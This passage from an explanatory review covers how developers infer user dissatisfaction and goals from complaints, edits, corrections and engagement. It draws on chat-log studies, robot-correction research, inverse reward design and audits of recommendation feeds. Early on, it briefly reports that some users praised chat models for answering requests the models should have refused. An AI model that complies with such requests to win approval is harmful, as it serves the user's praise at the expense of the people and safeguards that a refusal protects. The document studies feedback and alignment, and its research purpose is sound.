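These counts depend heavily on how dissatisfaction is defined. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, and positive feedback was rare, yet GPT-4 labelled only 12% of WildFeedback's conversations as dissatisfied. The sample is tiny and the two figures measure different things, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues count a request like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot did not fully satisfy the user.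 That user might still have given the plot a thumbs-up. A developer who reads that 12% or 80% of users were unhappy needs to know which definition was used.

LMSYS users came to a website for comparing models, and many were testing them with odd or badly defined tasks. WildChat users were more often trying to get something done, and wrote longer and more complex instructions. In both datasets, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In some cases, users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback, because they made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether users praised the response, criticised it or did neither.

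### Comparison with users' own labels

Two readers can agree about whether a user is dissatisfied and both be wrong. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. The English data, from a dataset released in 2024, contains 824 user messages from 107 conversations. The researchers labelled a message as dissatisfied if it immediately followed a response that the user had marked, which was true of 17.8% of the messages. A message could therefore be labelled as dissatisfied without showing any annoyance.

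The researchers measured detection with the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector scores each message, and the researchers rank the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied. Moving down the list raises recall, the share of all dissatisfied messages found so far, but usually lowers precision, the share of messages covered so far that are dissatisfied. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision at each dissatisfied message. For example, if two of ten messages are dissatisfied and the detector ranks them first and fourth, precision is 100% at the first and 50% at the second, so the area is about 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about the share of dissatisfied messages, which was 17.8% in the study's data.

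| Detector | Assistant's response only | User's message only | Response and message | Previous and current messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-small, trained on the data | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, given two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Outlier detection (best version) | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

BERT-small, a tiny language model that the researchers trained for the task, achieved the best result, about 33%. GPT-5.1, a far more capable model given only instructions and a couple of examples, reached about 26%. Both beat chance, but a developer using these rankings would mostly read messages from people who had no complaint.

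BERT-small also did almost as well without seeing the user's reaction. It scored 32.0% from the assistant's response alone, a drop of about one point, which is much smaller than the variation between runs. It may have learned which responses tend to disappoint people. Its score may also have been inflated because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would keep each conversation entirely in one set or the other. For GPT-5.1, which had no such training, the user's message was clearly more informative than the response.

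GPT-5.1 was worse at detecting dissatisfaction when given the assistant's response together with the user's message. Saito and colleagues trace at least some of the errors to changes of topic. In one conversation, the assistant explained how to connect a search function to a server, and the user replied with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". The GPT-based detectors flagged this reply, which had little to do with the response, although the user was not dissatisfied.

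Dissatisfied users sometimes give up and change the subject, but satisfied users also change the subject, and there are many more of them. Suppose people do so after 30% of disappointing responses and 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, 178 follow a disappointing response, and 53 of those change the subject. So do 123 of the other 822. If a detector flags every change of subject, 70% of its alarms are false, even though the sign is twice as common among dissatisfied users. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* instead treats moving on as approval, which would misclassify the 53 messages from dissatisfied users who changed the subject.

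Some users change their style when a response disappoints them, but others don't. The outlier detectors, which look for messages that are unusual compared with the rest, improved when they were also given the user's previous message, because it helped reveal these changes. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then replied only "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received them, and wrote "5 more". The detectors missed this user's dissatisfaction because the two messages looked alike.

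The benefit of seeing the previous message largely disappeared in small samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations. In one Japanese chat, a user told the assistant "No" and explained that they meant a programme currently on television. Under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' definitions, this clearly counts as pointing out an error with a correction, yet the user had not marked the response as dissatisfying. For that user, correcting the assistant may have been a normal part of getting an answer. A detector can therefore correctly identify a correction but wrongly infer that the user was dissatisfied.

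### Complaints about older models

WildChat and LMSYS record what people disliked about the models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer of the obvious mistakes that are easy to complain about, so the mix of complaints has probably changed. Public evidence is scarce because the companies that run the newer models hold most of the logs. Liu and colleagues cite this lack of newer logs as a reason for using old ones, and WildFeedback also relies on WildChat, although its paper appeared in July 2026.

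Users may not give less negative feedback as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot. Other researchers had found 48 errors in those conversations but only 11 instances of feedback, so users responded to at most about a quarter of the errors. Negative feedback was more than twice as common in the LMSYS chats, even though the models were much better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more from a fluent assistant and talk to it more as they would to a person. They also predict that requests for clarification, the feedback hardest to tell apart from ordinary curiosity, will become more common as models improve.

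The Japanese conversations in Saito and colleagues' study are more recent, since the researchers collected them for the study and one response refers to 2025. Users were dissatisfied before 50 of their 192 messages, or 26%. Only 26 conversations, all from paid volunteers, can't establish how often current assistants disappoint people, but they do show that users still had plenty to object to. A developer could get a better figure by asking a random sample of users to mark the disappointing responses in their own recent chats. These labels would also show how many disappointing responses the automatic detector had missed.

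## Inferring a goal from a complaint

Even with a perfect detector, a developer may know that the manager disliked her summary but not what she wanted instead. Several goals could explain the same complaint. How strongly the complaint favours one goal depends on how likely she would have been to make it under each.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for many kinds of feedback to robots. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed the options for her. Each option leads to some result, and her goal gives every result a score r. She tends to choose options with high scores but sometimes makes mistakes:

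P(she chooses c) = e^(β × r(c)) / sum of e^(β × r(option)) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the one developers use for preference pairs in RLHF.

To use the formula, a researcher has to decide what the person's options were and what each leads to. For example, someone who presses a robot's stop button could have let the robot finish its planned path, but chose to make it stand still from then on. The robot can therefore infer that standing still is probably better than finishing the path.

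| Feedback | Assumed options | What the choice suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two results on display | The chosen result is better than the other |
| Correction | Every change she could have made | Her change improves the result more than other changes would |
| Stop command | Stop the system or let it continue | Stopping is better than continuing |
| Bare complaint | Approve or object | The result is worse than the one she expected |
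| Complaint in words | Everything she might have said | Results that fit her words are better than results that fit other remarks |

A bare complaint is closest to what Jeon and colleagues call punishment, though they do not list complaints as a separate type. They interpret punishment relative to what the person expected, because earlier experiments found that people reward and punish robots that way. The manager might therefore accept a summary in March and reject an equally good one in April, after a better assistant has raised her expectations.

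In Jeon and colleagues' account of language, which also covers complaints made in words, what a person chose not to say is evidence of what they want. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, if the manager replies "Put the price rise first", the summary's length probably bothers her less than its order, because she could have written "Shorter". This inference fails if she had no way to mention length, as when an app offers only a thumbs-down button. Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person's options aren't listed, a researcher may guess them wrongly and so infer the wrong goal.

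People choose what kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests its plan was too bad to be worth correcting. Likewise, a manager who discards a draft without editing it may think it is beyond repair, although she may also be short of time.

### Three possible goals

Suppose the manager wants a summary that is short, in plain language, or includes the figures. She has only one of these goals, and each is equally likely. The assistant writes a short, plain summary without figures, and she answers "no". The chance that she would reject this summary was 10% if she wanted a short one or a plain one, and 70% if she wanted figures. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each goal by the chance of rejection under that goal, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one.

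| Goal | Probability before | Chance of rejection | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Plain | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.11 |
| Figures | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.78 |

When she rejects the summary, the probability that she wanted figures rises from 33% to 78%. If she had approved it, that probability would have fallen to 14%.

Now suppose the summary is long, full of jargon and without figures, so that she has a 70% chance of rejecting it whatever her goal. After a bare "no", each goal still has a probability of one third, so the assistant has learned that the summary was bad but nothing about which goal she has. Comparisons have the same limit. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two routes across a room, one of which crosses a rug. Her choice shows what she thinks of walking on the rug, but because both routes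 reach the target, it doesn't show whether she cares about reaching it.

The wording of her complaint can distinguish between the three goals even when the summary meets none of them. If she would ask "Where are the numbers?" half the time when she wanted figures, and only 1% of the time otherwise, that question raises the probability that she wanted figures to 96%.

These results depend on β. In the first example, the formula gives rejection chances of 10% and 70% if β is 1 and the summary scores 2.2 points above her expectations under the first two goals and 0.85 points below them under the third. With the same scores, the probability of figures after the rejection would be 97% if β were 2, but only 55% if β were ½. A developer who overestimates how carefully users judge results will therefore be too confident about what they want.

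### Corrections to robots

A correction can carry more information than a "no" because the person also shows a better result. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) studies people who push a robot arm while it is working. Suppose the arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. A conventional robot yields to the push but returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues built a robot that instead treats the push as evidence that its goal is wrong.

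The robot scores a path by adding up features, such as height and speed, each multiplied by a weight. A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly to estimate the path the person had in mind. It then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. If the corrected path is lower, the weight on height falls, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

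Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this learning robot and a conventional one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Each task took 15 seconds, and the robot always began with the wrong goal. Participants pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and it followed the intended path more closely. They rated how well each robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot 5.1 and the conventional one 1.7. They found the two about equally predictable.

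The robot's task was easier in the experiment than in ordinary use. The researchers chose the goals and showed participants the desired path beforehand, so participants already knew the goal the robot had to infer. The robot also had to consider only two features, which the researchers had picked in advance as the relevant ones. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task, such as whether it should also carry a mug low the next day.

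Later research used more of the feedback people give. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how several pushes relate to one another instead of interpreting each one alone. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines corrections with comparisons and with demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot the whole task. Combining types of feedback makes sense because they are useful at different stages. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot had little information about the goal, and comparisons were better later for finer adjustments.

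### Edits to text

The manager also makes a correction when she rewrites part of a summary before sending it on. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which a system writes down what a user seems to prefer and uses that description the next time. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, finds earlier documents similar to the new one, has a language model merge the preferences inferred from them, and adds the merged description to the instructions for the next draft. If the user then edits the draft substantially, the model infers a new preference to explain the edits. If she changes little, CIPHER keeps the description it used, because a model asked to explain the lack of edits would wrongly infer that she had no preferences.

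GPT-4 played both the writing assistant and the user. The simulated user had a hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia pages and a tweet with emojis for research abstracts. The researchers counted how many tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 documents.

| Method | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
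| One preference learned for all documents (best version) | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents led to at least 20% more editing than learning nothing. Edits to an encyclopaedia summary may show that the user wants bullet points there, but bullet points could ruin a children's story.

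Fewer edits did not always mean that CIPHER had identified the right preference. On emails, the version that needed the fewest edits wrote a description closer to the true preference than to any other only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three other versions did so more often but needed more editing. The automatic similarity score used to compare the descriptions may explain part of this mismatch.

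Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries according to an assigned preference. These editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and 77% of those written with the true preference. A model given the right preference sometimes carries it out badly, so a developer who treats every edit as a new preference will infer some that users don't have. The simulated user's preferences were also fixed and written down in advance, which real users' preferences often aren't. This is the bigger gap in the evidence, and replacing GPT-4 with a current model would not close it.

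Users' follow-up messages can serve the same purpose as edits. Li and colleagues used the unmet expectations they had collected from such messages to build LENS, which estimates a user's likely expectations from the opening request and passes them to an unchanged language model as numbers rather than text. When GPT-4o rated how well responses met users' expectations on a five-point scale, LENS raised one small model's score from 2.17 to 2.37 and another's from 2.39 to 2.50. The gains are modest, but LENS had to estimate expectations before users had reacted to any response.

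### The request as evidence

The manager asked for a short, accurate summary, then complained about the price rise. An assistant that takes her request as her full goal would conclude that she was inconsistent. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest treating the stated goal as evidence too, and interpreting it in light of the situations the person had in mind.

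Their example is an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she doesn't mention lava. When the robot later meets lava, it should not take her omission as permission to drive through. A goal with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place she considered, so she had no reason to include one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people tend to state goals that work well in the situations they expect:

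P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ e^(β × average true score of the resulting behaviour in the expected situations)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If two possible goals lead to the same behaviour in those situations, we can't use the stated goal to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to the manager. She may want every summary to be short, or she may want short summaries that put any price change first. For reports without price changes, both goals call for the same summary. If she had such reports in mind, her request is equally likely under either goal, but her complaint about the price rise distinguishes the two.

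Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds where lava appeared only after the engineer had stated her goal. Their robot chose the path that scored best under the worst of the plausible goals, and in simple worlds it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, but it avoided lava more often than a robot that took the stated goal literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to reason from behaviour planned on squares already labelled, which made it harder to work out what the stated goal left uncertain. The engineer was also simulated, so the experiments don't show how real people choose what to state.

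This caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. An equally cautious assistant might put every figure in every summary in case the manager wanted one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a way to reduce the uncertainty itself. The designer states a separate goal for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as independent pieces of evidence. Similarly, the manager could say what she wants from a contract, a supplier's report and a set of minutes separately, instead of trying to write one instruction for all three.

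These methods assume that a true goal exists before anyone states it. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer knows it "implicitly". That is hard to reconcile with Slovic's evidence that people form some preferences while choosing. If the manager began to care about the price rise only when she read the summary, her original request contains no evidence of that preference.

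### Blaming the wrong cause

People rarely change only the thing they mean to change. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down may also tilt the cup, and under the update rule above the robot would learn that she wants the cup tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the robot research, therefore restricts each update to the single feature most closely related to the push. This makes the robot learn more slowly when she wants to change two things at once.

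Complaints about text raise the same difficulty. If a manager rejects a summary that lacks figures and uses bullet points, either or both could be the reason. The assistant could add the figures and keep the bullet points in the next draft. If she accepts that draft, the missing figures were probably the problem. Changing both would be more likely to please her immediately, but the assistant wouldn't learn what she had objected to.

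The mistake behind a complaint may also have begun before the latest response. Suppose the manager approves an outline without noticing that it omits prices, then objects to the finished summary. A system that attributes the complaint to the latest response will penalise the summary, even though it followed the outline faithfully and the mistake began there. Jeon and colleagues sketch a kind of feedback they call credit assignment, in which a person picks the best segment of a robot's path. A chat assistant could instead ask where the work first went wrong.

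### Misjudging why people complain

The manager may reject a summary because the supplier's news is bad or because the assistant took too long. If that makes her reject 40% of summaries that meet her goal, where the assistant assumes 10%, then her "no" to the summary without figures should raise the probability of figures to 47%, not 78%. Repetition makes the error worse. After two rejections of similar drafts, the assistant would put the probability at 96%, when the correct value is about 60%. Both calculations treat the rejections as independent given her goal, an assumption that Jeon and colleagues also make when they combine feedback. If one bad mood caused both rejections, even 60% is too high. Jeon and colleagues caution that with a wrong model of the human, a robot may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand. (Uneven reporting, discussed earlier, distorts these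 probabilities too.)

The true goal may also be missing from the list. If the manager wanted the supplier's reasons, the assistant would still divide 100% of the probability among short, plain and figures. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is right. It proposes that the robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain what the person did, and learn less from actions they can't explain.

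A crude version is to add "something else" to the list of goals. Suppose all four goals are equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that the manager would say "no" if her goal were "something else". Her "no" would then raise the probability of the "figures" goal only to 50%. The unknown goal would have a probability of 36%, which is a good reason to ask her before rewriting anything.

Some formal models exclude whole classes of goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the stated reward as an approximation of an unknown true one, but it considers only rewards that depend on the outcome, not on how the system reached it. If the manager objected that the assistant had emailed the supplier to check a figure, a goal defined only by the quality of the summary would not explain her complaint.

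### Goals that change during the task

Losey and colleagues treat the goal as constant within a task, though they note that it can change between tasks and even from day to day. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change over time, and Li and colleagues leave changing expectations to future work. But users of EvalGen changed their criteria while grading a single set of outputs. If the manager wants figures in the first draft and brevity in the third, a system that combines all her complaints may produce a compromise she never wanted.

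An assistant can allow for changing goals by giving older evidence less weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the manager picks a new goal at random between drafts. The probability that she wants figures then falls from 78% to 69% before she reads the next draft. But if the assistant discounts old evidence too quickly, it will forget preferences that haven't changed, and she will have to repeat herself. It also needs to distinguish a changed goal from one that depends on the document. A manager who wants figures from suppliers' reports but none in staff newsletters hasn't changed her mind, even if her complaints seem to contradict each other.

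Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be key to correcting badly specified goals. The manager can answer "Did you want the figures?" in a few seconds, and the assistant then doesn't have to estimate how often she complains. But if she had not yet thought about figures, the question may give her a new preference rather than reveal one she already had.

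## When users' choices and complaints disagree

Suppose the manager watches videos on an app for an hour after work most evenings, then complains the next morning that the app wastes her time. Jeon and colleagues would treat both the watching and the complaint as choices that serve her goal, but the watching suggests she values the app and the complaint suggests she doesn't. The developer has to decide how much to trust each.

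### Choice as the only evidence

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. A preference inferred from someone's choices is called a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed the theory in 1938, hoping to make economics an empirical science by removing psychological concepts that nobody could observe, according to *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*. Classical models started with preferences, such as a liking for pleasure, and derived choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts with choices and treats a preference as only a formal way of representing them. The theory can therefore show that a person's choices are inconsistent with one another, but it can't represent the idea that she chose something she didn't want.

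Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that a choice need not express what a person values. A guest who takes the smallest slice of cake out of politeness may want the largest. Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines a modern defence of revealed preference theory, which holds that Sen's arguments do not undermine it. If "preference" just means a pattern of choices, then by definition the manager prefers to watch. But a developer who adopts that definition can't cite her preference as evidence that the app is good for her.

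### Two selves sharing control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely tries to make users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants more, in which case the user goes straight on to the next video. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The researchers call p the content's moreishness, by analogy with potato chips that people keep eating after they have had enough.

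The reflective self also benefits from the videos, but only for a while. Each one is worth v to her on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each video there is a probability q that she still wants another. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos, and then she watches a further p/(1 − p) before the impulsive self loses interest. So

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

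net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The manager wants ten videos, gains 1 from each, and loses 1 on every video after that.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (would be 29) | 0 (would be −9) |

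When a developer keeps choosing videos that are harder to stop watching, the manager who watches them nearly doubles her viewing while her benefit falls by 90%. Her viewing peaks at 20 videos, when she gains nothing, and then she abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

Now suppose the developer finds videos that hold her reflective interest for twice as long (q = 0.95) and are not moreish at all. She again watches 20 videos, but her net benefit is 20. Session length is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which kind of improvement took place.

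Time spent can also be misleading even when people aren't acting on impulse, because some content takes longer to give them what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The manager likewise spends longer with an assistant that needs six drafts than with one that gets the summary right the first time.

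Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a party host can safely refill whenever the bowl is empty. They suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform to find out whether its content is more like salad or chips. If the manager wants to watch ten videos but watches 14, the four extra imply that p is 0.8.

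The researchers did not fit this theoretical model to data. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which makes the morning complaint correct by definition. But the manager may enjoy her evenings and merely feel guilty about them afterwards.

### The complaint button as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, combined a few complaints with a large amount of data on other behaviour. They studied Twitter's notifications, which tell a user, for example, that several friends liked a post. In their model, the user either values a notification or doesn't, and this can't be observed directly. Clicks, replies and time spent reading are noisy signs of it. To estimate how strongly each sign indicates value, they needed one behaviour whose relation to value they already knew, which they called an anchor. They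 chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that users never do this on a notification they value.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the anchor works.

1. The developer assumes how many notifications users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users valued half of those an algorithm had chosen, and none of a comparison set that Twitter had sent at random.
2. Suppose users click on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. The valued half must then have a click rate of 30%, since 10% and 30% average 20%. Out of 100,000 chosen notifications, users click on 15,000 that they value and 5,000 that they don't.
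3. Users press "See less often" on 500 of the notifications they clicked on. By assumption all 500 belong to the unvalued 5,000, so each complaint represents ten unvalued notifications.
4. Before complaining, users had lingered for more than 12 seconds on 100 of the 500. The developer infers that they lingered on about 1,000 of the unvalued 5,000. If they lingered on 8,000 notifications in total, they valued 7,000 of those, and so lingering implies an 87.5% chance of value.

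This is inverse probability weighting again, but here the weighted complaints also help the developer to interpret the behaviour of people who never complain.

The real calculation used three days of data from millions of users and included many more behaviours. The probability of value was 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 93% after a reply and 95% after lingering for more than 12 seconds. The method also accounted for combinations of behaviours. If a user opened Twitter from a notification on the phone's home screen and then stayed active, the probability was 91%. It was 64% if she was already in the app when she clicked, since she might have stayed active anyway.

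An earlier version of the model gave absurd results. It estimated a 32% probability that a user valued a notification they had clicked on, below the 50% the researchers had assumed before seeing any behaviour. Users often click on a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer like it, so clicks and complaints tended to occur together. The results became reasonable once the researchers included this connection in the model.

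The method depends on what users mean when they press "See less often". They may want fewer notifications rather than none, since a user could value a notification but find five a week too many. She might also press the button by accident, or because she is angry with the sender. The method can allow for a small share of such presses, but the researchers set that share to zero.

This method also works only if the people who press the button behave like those who dislike a notification and say nothing. But people who complain may give up on a notification sooner. Suppose that users in the example lingered on 3,000 of the unvalued notifications, not 1,000. The probability that users valued a notification they lingered on would then be 62.5%, and the developer would be promoting many notifications that people read without wanting them.

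The comparison with random notifications is another weak point. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn that if Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, users might click more on its choices without valuing them more. They checked that the probabilities were in a sensible order but did not compare them with users' own accounts of what they valued, although they recommend doing so.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

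A later study did ask users. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

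Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so users' behaviour favoured the algorithm even though their ratings of its political tweets did not.

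Milli, Carroll and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. Hostility fell mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So what users say they want can be partisan too, and a platform that follows it may show people more of what they already believe. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have offered more civil tweets from the other side.

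The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment on Twitter, now X. Recent work suggests that the disagreement isn't limited to that moment. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange news feeds to their own taste and compared the results with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants didn't shut out opposing views, though, which is more encouraging than the Twitter result. Of those interviewed, 30% were political independents, which may explain the difference.

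How a platform asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described their wishes in an interview and then compared a feed built from it with a baseline feed. They preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference in the remaining cases. Others filled in a structured form instead and were almost evenly split, preferring the feed built from their answers 33% of the time and the baseline 28%. This fits Slovic's account of how preferences form.

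### Whether complaint buttons change the feed

A user who dislikes her recommendations can complain to the recommendation system, but her complaint helps only if the system gives it enough weight relative to what she watches. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube in a 2022 study.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed an extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, one of three other kinds of negative feedback, or, for a control group, nothing. Another group had no button. The analysis covered 22,722 participants and about 568 million recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, each with one video that a participant had rejected and one that YouTube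 later recommended to them. If the two were too similar, the later one counted as a bad recommendation.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented, relative to the control group:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
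| Not interested | 11% |

Because assignment was random, the buttons probably caused these reductions. It is less clear that the reductions should have been larger. Mozilla concedes that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic for good, and that people may have kept watching similar videos, which would have given YouTube a reason to recommend more. The experiment measured changes in recommendations, not the company's motives, so it doesn't establish Mozilla's conclusion that YouTube isn't really interested in what its users want.

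Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the same "Not interested" button. They programmed simulated users to watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of it. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" on the homepage removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. Much of the gap is probably due to the simulated users complaining persistently and without lapses, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed a button occasionally and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. The button seems to work for people who use it with that much discipline, but few people have it, and 44% of those whom Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed didn't know the button existed.

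An easier button might at least produce more complaints. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, participants who had the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a statistically significant difference.

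The best recent evidence comes from a study of TikTok by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They created automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with identical viewing histories so that any later difference would come from how the copies behaved. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic to the end and then marked it "Not Interested". Both reduced the amount of content on the topic, but marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. TikTok therefore gave the complaint considerable weight, even though the account had just watched the video.

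For a final 200 videos, some of the copies stopped objecting and began to watch the topic again. In many cases it came to dominate their feeds again, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. This serves a user who has rediscovered cooking, but if a user who is trying to stop gambling has one bad evening, the system treats her lapse as a change of mind, because the viewing record looks the same in both cases. The system could ask users who have rejected a topic before bringing it back.

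These results can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found significant changes. Small changes in how the simulated users behaved also affected the results. The YouTube figures are now more than three years old, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong with complaint buttons than of how YouTube works today.

### What behaviour can correct

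Behavioural data have advantages over complaints. They cover people who never complain, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observation does. On Twitter, engagement was a fair guide overall, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices once non-political tweets were included.

A user's behaviour can also show that a complaint was overstated. If the manager calls a summary useless at the end of a bad day, then sends it to her director without changing a word, the summary was probably good enough. One irritable remark is weaker evidence than several months in which she used almost every summary she received.

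People may also state preferences that make them look good. A user might say in a survey that she wants more documentaries and then stop watching each one after two minutes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that ranks posts by personal values such as humility, but acknowledges that what people want to see may not match the values they hold. Someone who admires hard work may open a feed to relax, so even a sincere stated preference may be a poor guide to what the feed should contain.

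More data won't remove every error, however. The effects of passing moods tend to cancel out over a year of evenings, but moreishness lengthens viewing every time. With a year of viewing records, the developer could estimate very precisely how long the manager watches but would know no more about how long she wants to watch.

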